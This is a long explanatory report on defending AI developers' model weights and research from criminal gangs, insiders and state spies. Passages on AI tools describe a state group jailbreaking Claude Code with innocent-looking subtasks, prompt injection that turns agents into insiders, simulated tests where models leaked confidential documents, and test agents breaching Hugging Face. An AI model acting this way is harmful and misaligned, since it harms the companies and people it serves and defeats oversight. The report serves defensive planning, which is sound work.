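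Promptly installing vendors' fixes closes known flaws before criminals use them. But the attacks through LiteLLM and TanStack caught people who had just installed the newest version. OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that blocks any package until it has been public for a minimum time, but the two affected devices did not have it yet. Such a delay gives others time to spot malware, and even one day would have kept out Mistral's compromised packages. It also holds up security fixes, so a company needs a quick way to approve those by hand.

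A developer can limit what a stolen key can do by giving each key access to only one system, making it expire within hours or days, and capping how much it can spend. The cap matters for LLMjacking, where charges can build up quickly before anyone reads the bill. After a break-in, the developer has to replace every key the intruder could have seen, as OpenAI did for all the affected repositories. The software company Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack worm, at first believed it had dealt with the attack but later faced a ransom demand.

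Supplier review starts with a list of who holds the company's data and who has keys to its systems. After the breach, Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted the data there, but some of it might never have needed to be sent. Sending suppliers less data is more useful than asking them to fill in security questionnaires, partly because suppliers have suppliers of their own. A customer who had checked Fireworks thoroughly could still have missed the weakness at its cloud provider.

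These measures make a break-in slower and less profitable, though not impossible, and a criminal who wants money can usually find an easier victim. There are exceptions. A worm like TeamPCP's infects whoever installs the wrong package, so being harder to rob than other companies gives no protection. A gang with a paying client may need data from one particular developer. Hackers who want fame, as some members of Lapsus$ apparently did, may prefer a well-known victim. And if a gang thinks a developer would pay an exceptionally large ransom for its weights, it may find no easier victim with anything comparable to steal.

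### Whether planners worry too much about states

In *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a 2024 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Selena Larson argued that security specialists put too much emphasis on state-backed hackers relative to criminals. Many specialists came from government and brought its interest in spies with them, she wrote, and spies also have a certain glamour. Criminals have become rich enough to buy zero-days and develop their own tools, and ransomware gangs took in about $1 billion in 2023. In her view, most organisations are far more likely to be targeted by a criminal than by an intelligence service.

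Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, handled almost four times as many criminal intrusions as state-backed ones in 2024. In February 2026, Google said it had not observed state hacking groups attacking leading models directly, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

But such counts leave out state thefts that nobody detected. Mandiant's figures also cover every kind of business, and a leading AI developer interests foreign governments much more than the average retailer does. The damage also differs, because a gang that steals code may end up asking $25,000 for it, while a state could use stolen weights or insights for years.

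Larson is probably right about most companies, and about how much damage ordinary criminals do. Her argument is weaker for the few developers whose models a state would make a priority. The two threats also overlap, because states use the criminal market themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Russian military hackers using malware from criminal forums, which is cheap and harder to trace to them. A developer that keeps its passwords out of those forums is harder for both criminals and states to attack.

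### What AI tools add

AI tools can already do some of the work of skilled attackers, as in the extortion campaign against 17 organisations that one criminal ran with a coding agent. The best-known example is a state operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while humans made a handful of decisions, such as whether to use a stolen password.

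The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, so AI mainly supplied labour. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and people had to check its results. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot easily verify it. On the same day, RAND published *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), which still described the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled attacks as unknown.

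Laboratory tests give a cleaner measurement of what a model can do alone. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of a full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. But the network had no security staff or tools to detect intruders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger to small, poorly monitored companies than of the danger to an AI developer with a security team.

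In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to reach private OpenAI code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The researchers were professionals, so the case does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

In February 2026, Google had seen sellers advertise hacking tools with autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps unaided), but had no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack. By September, it described a suspected criminal who had built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, and had captured thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the suspect had broken into one organisation's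 cloud systems before the agents took over. The agents fixed their own technical problems and kept changing internet addresses without an operator.

AI tools help criminals most with work made up of many small digital tasks, such as scanning for exposed keys or trying thousands of passwords. They help much less with getting an accomplice hired, entering a building or finding a trustworthy buyer for stolen weights. A small gang with good AI tools may therefore match a syndicate in the digital part of an operation but remain amateurish in the rest.

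Defenders can use the same tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The agents were OpenAI models under test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI argued afterwards that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses. A developer has an advantage because it can search all of its own code before an outsider sees any of it. It still has to install the fixes, which can take longer than finding the weaknesses. When the TanStack worm arrived, OpenAI had already chosen a setting that would have stopped the worm but had not yet applied it to every device.

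## Insiders: employees, contractors and AI agents with access

Criminal gangs put much of their effort into getting a working password and finding their way around the victim's network. A new employee gets a password on the first day and learns the network on the job. An insider with no budget or hacking skill can therefore be as dangerous as a syndicate with a million dollars, and RAND ranks the two at the same level.

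Insiders can skip most of the work of a theft because they already have access. In the imagined theft that began with a false recruiter, the intruders needed several steps to reach the test server that held the spare copy of the weights. A researcher who used that server every day could have started there, and would also have known that the copy existed and perhaps which transfers the security team checked.

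Theft can also look like ordinary work. An engineer who opens forty design documents in an evening may be stealing them or preparing for a meeting. But insiders risk more than an anonymous gang abroad, because the company knows who they are and the police can find them.

### Six kinds of insider

| Type | What the person does | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Shares a link too widely, talks too freely, pastes code into an outside service | Scans for exposed files; staff who feel safe reporting their own mistakes |
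| Aggrieved | Takes or damages material after a dispute or dismissal | A manager who knows about the dispute; unusual deletions or changes |
| Job-changer | Copies work to use at the next employer or in a start-up | Large transfers in the months before resigning; an undisclosed second job |
| Leaker on principle | Gives material to the public, the press or a regulator | Often only the publication itself |
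| Recruited | Steals for somebody who pays or threatens them | Unexplained money, hidden contacts, interest in files unrelated to the job |
| Planted | Takes the job in order to steal | A false identity or work history; logins from the wrong place |

Background checks are meant to find people with a motive to do harm, so they don't help with careless staff. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing some open training data, had published a link that gave access to 38 terabytes of internal storage. It included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and internal messages. Technical controls can catch a link like that, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such controls don't work against an employee who gives away a technique in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

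An aggrieved insider may prefer damage to theft. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. An employee planted to steal has good reason to behave well until the theft. The security training company KnowBe4 disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews. The company caught him only because he loaded malware onto his new laptop almost at once, and he would have been much harder to find if he had waited.

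### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI developer took place at Google. Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps the chips in Google's data centres run AI jobs efficiently, so he had authorised access to confidential documents about those data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) details what prosecutors allege he did with them, and a jury later convicted him of the thefts.

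Ding took infrastructure secrets, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of secrets in the case consisted of model weights. The documents could not have given anybody a copy of Google's Gemini model, but they could have helped a company build the computers to train its own model. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

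Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. This method helped him avoid Google's system for monitoring certain data transfers, presumably because the new PDFs no longer looked like the original documents.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 stated that the company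 had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed Ding's activity on 2 December 2023, when he was in China and uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

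On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network activity logs and found the first set of uploads, more than 19 months after they had begun. Investigators also saw on camera footage that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

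Google had many standard protections, including badge checks, two-step sign-in and an alarm for employees whose badge and internet address were in different places. It also kept the logs that proved the uploads, but nobody looked through a year and a half of them until Ding was under suspicion. His publicity probably did as much to expose him as any security product. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone "on a marketing spree" with Google's technology.

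### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he took more than 500 files, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The later indictment covered more than 1,000 files and contained 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. At the trial, prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages and classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

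Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* listed the maximum prison terms the next day as 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. The judge had not yet sentenced him.

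Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of the verdict against Ding. Economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the government need not have arranged the theft (Courthouse News). In June 2026 he upheld the theft convictions and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he threw out the seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

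Chhabria wrote that the evidence did not show that Ding intended to help the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. Much of what prosecutors cited, including his application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, dates from late 2023.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge went above it because of what he called a "systematic, brazen effort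 to steal Google's property" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to establish when the owner still has the files and nobody has been shown to have used the copies.

Prison sentences for insider theft vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company working on missile detection, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Department of Justice. Planners should not rely on the threat of prison to deter an employee who hopes to found a company worth millions.

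Both sides in the Ding case have appealed. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and three related firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Courts can need years to decide whom a theft was meant to benefit, so a security team can hardly expect to know in advance. The controls that would have stopped Ding are the same whoever was meant to benefit.

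### A departing engineer and two leaked models

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model to a personal system shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI to protect the company during the case, without finding that he had stolen anything. xAI says it noticed the copying within weeks, but a departing employee can pass files to a new employer within hours.

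Two well-known leaks of model weights happened after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. The largest version was roughly 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. In January 2024 a Mistral model also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

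Neither leaker had to break in, and Meta and Mistral could not supervise them as an employer could. A developer that gives a partner the weights file in effect makes the partner's staff insiders. The developer can mark each copy differently so that a leaked one can be traced to its source, as Mistral had apparently done, but this helps only after the leak. Letting partners use the model through an interface avoids handing over the file.

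### Defences, step by step

The first step is to reduce the number of people with access, and no other measure is as simple. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing them in a given year, and that each decides independently. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 63%. With 50, it is about 5%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but having fewer people with access lowers the risk whatever the rate is. Access also has to end when somebody changes jobs inside the company, or the number of people with access will grow again.

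The developer can put an interface between most staff and the weights, so that researchers send tests and training jobs to a guarded system and get the results back. The system can also limit how fast data leaves it. At one megabit a second, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to copy out. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need to see more of the raw numbers, and the engineers who maintain the system may be able to change its rules, so both groups need closer supervision.

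For these exceptions, the developer can require two people to approve each access. Anthropic listed this control, along with a limit on outgoing data, among its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A lone thief then has to persuade or deceive a colleague, which may not be as hard as it sounds. A former intern of Ding's scanned his badge because he asked. The second approver should therefore work in a different team, see exactly what will be copied and where it will go, and have no reason to fear refusing.

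Monitoring looks for behaviour that is unusual for a person or for others in the same job, such as a sudden interest in another team's designs. False alarms limit its value. In a company with 5,000 staff, five of them thieves, a system that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everybody else will flag about 54 people, of whom only four or five are guilty. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to accuse someone, though it does justify a quiet look at the records. Investigators learn more when they combine signals. Ding's uploads, his travel and his undisclosed company would each have had an innocent explanation, but together they were hard to explain away.

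The last step comes when somebody leaves. The company closes the person's accounts, collects their devices and reviews what they have copied. The review has to go back far enough to find earlier copying. One that covered the 90 days before Ding's resignation would have caught the uploads of December 2023 but missed the whole of the first set. Google could also have looked further back on 8 December, but it accepted his signed statement instead, which is useful in court but does not replace a search of the logs.

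These steps protect files much better than ideas. Employees remember what they have worked on, and California, where many AI developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The main remaining defence is compartmentalisation, which limits what each researcher learns.

### What the defences cost

Compartmentalisation slows research. A team that cannot see another team's results may repeat its failed experiments or miss a method that would have solved its problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two of their five levels of protection for insights impose little burden. The third adds a formal programme against insider threats and rules for classifying data, which they expect an ordinary company could manage. The top two can involve isolated buildings, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication.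 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting insights than when protecting weights.

Monitoring and vetting staff also reduces trust and makes hiring harder. Skilled researchers can choose among employers, and some will turn down a company that reads their messages or asks about their debts. Those who stay may stop reporting their own mistakes if they expect punishment, which makes careless leaks harder to find. Employers can reduce these problems by telling staff what they monitor and by applying the same rules to executives, who often have the widest access.

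Suspecting people because of their nationality also does harm. Researchers who took their first degrees in China made up about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in a 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo, slightly more than those who took theirs in the United States. Even if 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example came from one country, and all five thieves were among them, 99.5% of that group would be innocent. A company that treated them all as suspects would insult and perhaps lose hundreds of good researchers, and it would overlook any thief from another country.

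American prosecutors have made this mistake, or at least appeared to. In 2021 a judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu of every charge in a case brought under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The Biden administration ended the programme the following year. In 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

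Foreign intelligence services pressure people who have relatives in their home countries, so a developer can't ignore foreign ties. It can ask everybody the same questions about outside jobs, investments and approaches from strangers, and offer help to anyone under pressure. In Ding's case, the revealing facts were the uploads and the hidden company, since his nationality would not have distinguished him from thousands of honest colleagues.

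Whistleblowers need protection from the tools that catch thieves. An employee who believes a model is dangerous may have to show confidential documents to a regulator, and a monitoring system will record only that someone copied files. Even people who know the facts can find it hard to tell a whistleblower from a thief. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and had earlier warned board members about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his warnings.

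American law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars leading AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. A company can add a reporting channel that its security team cannot read, and tell staff in writing which disclosures it will never punish. Publishing the weights is different, because a regulator can investigate a danger without them and nobody can undo their release.

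### AI agents as insiders

Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and repair systems inside their own networks. An agent needs credentials for this work and often uses those of the engineer who started it, so its activity looks like the engineer's. It can also read the company's code faster than any new employee. Planners now count agents as insiders because defences at the edge of the network don't stop a program that has valid access.

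An outsider can turn an agent against its owner by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. If the agent follows them, the outsider gains an insider's access without bribing anyone. An agent may also do harm without outside help. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where some leaked confidential documents to a rival when this served their assigned goal. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

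Some defences against employees have no equivalent for agents. A developer can't deter an agent with the threat of prison, and testing, the nearest thing to a background check, may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Agents also work quickly and in large numbers, so one weakness can affect hundreds of copies before a person reads the first alarm.

In other ways an agent is easier to control than a colleague. The developer can record every command the agent gives without hurting staff morale, and can issue credentials that open one system and expire when the task ends. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its actions are logged separately from the engineer's. A person should approve any access to the weights and any large transfer out of the network. Approval from a second copy of the same model is not enough, because whatever misled the first copy could also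 mislead the second.

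## Foreign intelligence services

An intelligence service can use every method open to a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and it has its own government's permission to break foreign law. It also doesn't need to earn money from an operation.

### What a state can do that a gang cannot

RAND contrasts an attacker with one or two zero-days (flaws unknown to the defender), as a crime syndicate might have, with one that has fifty. Monitoring software and a second line of defence may be enough against two zero-days, because the attacker could run out of them before reaching the weights. An attacker with fifty can disable the monitoring and still have plenty left for the second line. China has an advantage in building such a stock because its law requires people who find flaws to report them to the state. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to know of most flaws reported from China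 before anybody has fixed them. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

States can also intercept communications on a large scale. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon used American broadband companies to spy on politicians and the intelligence community in 2024. (The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, argues for action against China and gives only one side.) Such access could let an intelligence service learn which engineers work on a model, whom they trust and when they travel.

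When a developer's staff travel, the service's agents may be able to reach a device without entering the developer's offices. News outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, during a trip to China in 2007. A service can also hire local criminals for a burglary closer to the developer, and they never learn who is paying them.

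A state can threaten an engineer, as a gang can, but it can also jail the engineer's relatives. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. States can also pressure suppliers or buy them. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades.

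The people who run these operations seldom face arrest, since most work from their own country. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, was an exception. From about 2013 to 2018 he targeted aviation companies in the United States and France by recruiting insiders and coordinating hacking attempts. Belgium arrested him in 2018 and sent him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021. The United States released him three years later in a prisoner exchange, which a criminal gang could not have arranged for one of its members.

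### Routine and top-priority operations

Even the most capable states run far more routine operations than top-priority ones. In a routine operation, the intelligence service mostly uses tools and access it already has, so it may move on if a target proves too difficult. In a top-priority operation, the service assigns people to study one company and build tools for its systems.

Saving money on research would rarely justify spending $1 billion to steal a model, since Mahmood cites an estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 cost up to $400 million. The theft could be worthwhile for a state that cannot train an equivalent model at any price. Mahmood cites another estimate that Chinese owners together have about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. A state with too few chips to train such a model might still be able to run a stolen one, which takes far fewer.

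Foreign intelligence services probably make a developer a priority target when its model can do something of military value that no open-weight model can, such as finding zero-days in large numbers. Defence contracts would make the developer more attractive, because a service that has the weights can search them for weaknesses in a system its adversary relies on. An international crisis could also make it more attractive, because a delay of a few months in getting the capability would matter more.

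No one will tell a developer when it becomes a top-priority target for a foreign intelligence service. RAND warns that some defences against top-priority operations could take years to build, so a company that waits for clear signs of one will probably start too late.

### A campaign through a supplier, an employee and a forged pass

Suppose an intelligence service wants the weights of a developer that guards them well. It first breaks into a small company that sells software for managing data centres and hides its own code in the next update, which the developer installs as usual. The code lets the service map the developer's internal network, but the weights are on separate servers that the software cannot reach.

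In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid code in updates to a network management product, which gave them a way into its customers' systems. RAND's list of those affected includes Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA, the agency that advises other American organisations on cybersecurity. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it.

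A recruiter might claim to work for a market research firm and pay one of the developer's engineers for general advice about the AI business. Over time, she pays him more and asks more specific questions. By the time she asks who approves transfers of the model weights, the engineer has already broken his contract, and she can threaten to expose him. He may never find out who she really works for. A recruiter can also appeal to an employee's beliefs, for example by posing as a campaigner for slower AI development to somebody who worries about its pace.

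American prosecutors described a similar recruitment at Twitter, where two employees looked up the account details of critics of the Saudi government. In 2022, a jury convicted one of them of acting as a Saudi agent. The other had fled to Saudi Arabia.

In the last stage, the service uses a zero-day to steal the secret key that the developer's sign-in system uses to issue digital passes. It can then forge a pass for any employee. Moving the weights takes two approvals, so the engineer gives one and the service gives the other in a colleague's name. The service sends the copy out over several months, disguised as the management software's normal traffic. In 2023 a group that Microsoft traced to China similarly used a stolen Microsoft key to forge passes to email accounts at dozens of organisations.

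Each of these defences would fail against the campaign if the developer relied on it alone:

| Defence | Why it fails on its own |
|---|---|
| Physical security keys for staff | A forged pass skips the sign-in that the keys protect |
| Prompt software updates | The first malicious code arrives in a genuine update, and the zero-day has no fix |
| Background checks | The engineer had nothing to hide when he was hired |
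| Approval by two people | The service controls one person and impersonates the other |
| Alarms for unusual traffic | The data leaves through a tool that is supposed to send data |
| Servers with no internet connection | The engineer can carry a device in and out |

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shows how much effort a state will put into reaching a disconnected machine. It exploited at least four zero-day vulnerabilities. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, its organisers attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant.

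The campaign against the developer could still fail if somebody notices that the management software has started contacting an unfamiliar server, or that a colleague has approved a transfer while on holiday. People often notice a change in the insider too. In almost 40% of the convictions in a US Defense Department study of employees who took protected material, others had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest.

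### What the extra defences do

RAND's security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop routine state operations, and SL5 is meant to stop top-priority ones. From SL4 on, a developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the most important points, because an attacker with enough zero-days can change how they behave.

**Isolated storage** keeps the weights on machines used for nothing else. SL4 allows a few controlled connections to the outside, while SL5 cuts them all except where customers need the model. Isolation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be isolated, had about 300 unintended outside connections a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware, all probably the work of states, that had reached isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. Developers can look for leaks by placing a harmless program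 beside the weights and having it try to reach the internet.

**Limits enforced in hardware** restrict how much data can leave, for instance with a cable that cannot carry more. At SL4, RAND suggests a yearly maximum of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief, and RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which a thief could copy within two years.

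A popular product could not work within this limit. If a million customers each received 1,000 words a day, the answers would total about six gigabytes a day and use up the yearly allowance in 17 days. For products at SL5, RAND instead proposes a sealed device that can run the model but cannot send out the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

Verified supply chains would address the first step of the imagined campaign. SL4 requires auditing the code built into all hardware and blocking any program that isn't on an approved list. RAND expects popular AI software to fail a strict review because it depends on so many outside components. A developer would therefore have to secure that software at great expense or write its own. SL5 also requires guards to inspect the isolated machines regularly for drill holes and swapped cables.

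**Shielding** protects against spying through the radio waves and sounds that computers give off and the changes in their power use. These signals carry too little data to leak terabytes of weights, but they can leak an encryption key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. A thief with the key can unlock an encrypted copy of the weights stolen some other way. Researchers have used equipment costing $3,000 to recover keys from outside the room. SL4 includes only simple precautions, such as keeping servers away from windows and thin shared walls. SL5 adds deliberate noise and delays, and protection equivalent to that for top secret material.

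SL4 vetting of staff is modelled on the checks for Americans who handle nuclear weapons. The developer also vets its investors, who could demand access. SL5 adds bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and others who handle sensitive material, but none of these measures protect staff members' relatives abroad.

**Compartmentalisation** would have made the recruited engineer less useful, because he would have known only part of the approval system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own AI tools can undo this. A coding assistant with access to every project may reveal one team's secrets to another. The risk matters more with a state than with a gang, because a state is better placed to use stolen insights and can seek them instead if the weights are too well guarded.

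RAND recommends that these measures form independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a large stock of zero-days could still defeat eight products that run similar software, so some of the layers should be physical, such as a slow cable whose maximum speed can't be raised by exploiting a software flaw.

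### Where the experts disagree

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data. Supporters thought the limits would prevent theft without disrupting normal work, while critics thought they would disrupt work and fail to prevent theft.

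The experts may disagree partly because commercial security specialists have rarely dealt with physical espionage, while former intelligence officers may have carried it out. This is only a guess, because RAND interviewed people from industry and government but did not sort their opinions by background. The disagreement over outgoing data may owe as much to the experts having different systems in mind, since a strict limit on that data is reasonable for a research site but impossible for a popular chatbot.

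They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. With it, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. In 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

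### Which states, and which companies they can compel

In their 2025 annual assessment, American intelligence agencies named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main state threats and described China as the most active and persistent threat to American networks. Mahmood cites the 2026 assessment on China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. All four governments routinely deny hacking foreign companies. China says it opposes all cyberattacks and accuses the United States of launching them.

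The list reflects who wrote it. A developer in China would put the United States first, and one in France might include both countries. RAND's examples of state methods include several American ones, such as the Crypto AG scheme and a collection of CIA hacking tools that leaked in 2017.

A state can also work through companies under its authority. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Chinese officials say they have never asked companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad. Mahmood goes too far in concluding that Chinese researchers at American companies have "little choice but to comply". Beijing has little hold over somebody in California with no family or property in China, and the law is not evidence that Beijing has approached any particular person.

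The law matters more for companies with offices and staff in China, which cannot easily refuse an order or tell a foreign customer about it. American companies can also receive secret orders, although a court may review them. The US Justice Department has accused the Chinese manufacturer Huawei of using normal business dealings to steal trade secrets, which Huawei denies. A developer should ask which governments could give orders to each of its suppliers, cloud providers and investors, and what each could hand over.

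### The developer's own government, and its hosts

A developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre depends on the government there. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Encryption protects a stored copy if the key is in another country, but the model has to be decrypted to run. The safest course is for a developer to keep its newest weights out of countries whose authorities it does not trust, and to serve customers there from elsewhere.

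A developer's own government has similar powers. American border officers once detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his return from Chile and pressed him to let them search his work phone, so they did not have to break into it. Staff who travel without sensitive data have none to give up at a border, but this does not protect data at headquarters if the government obtains a court order for it.

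Help from national security agencies can protect a developer from foreign intelligence services while exposing it more to its own government's. At SL5, RAND's highest security level, these agencies would recommend suppliers and perhaps provide software. They know well how foreign services work, but they have also secretly weakened security products. Besides the Crypto AG case, RAND cites reports that America's National Security Agency planted a weakness in a widely used method of generating random numbers. A developer can reduce its exposure by having independent engineers check what the agencies supply and by agreeing in writing who may see the weights.

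### What is confirmed, and whether a state needs to steal

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by a state or anyone else, according to Bengio and colleagues. There is better evidence of attempts to get into developers' systems. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, had unsuccessfully targeted OpenAI employees with personalised phishing emails.

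Claims of successful theft are much weaker. Mahmood repeats a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders at American developers believe states regularly steal weights. Employees may know how poor their company's defences are, but that shows only that a theft was possible. Mahmood also says that Linwei Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, although a judge has since overturned Ding's espionage convictions. The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, though, because few state operations become public.

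A sceptic can argue that states have easier options than theft. They can hire a developer's engineers, read published research, download open-weight models, or let their companies distil a leading model. Mahmood himself attributes much of China's progress to distillation, and puts the American lead at about seven months. If these easier and mostly legal methods keep the gap that small, stolen weights would save a state only a few months. Stealing them could also expose zero-days that an intelligence service would rather use against a foreign ministry or an army.

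States probably have little need to steal most models, because they can imitate them through distillation and published research. But the imitation often has gaps, and it may lack techniques that leave no trace in a model's answers. Both methods also depend on the developer's openness, so if a company stops publishing its research and blocks distillation, theft becomes one of the few options left.

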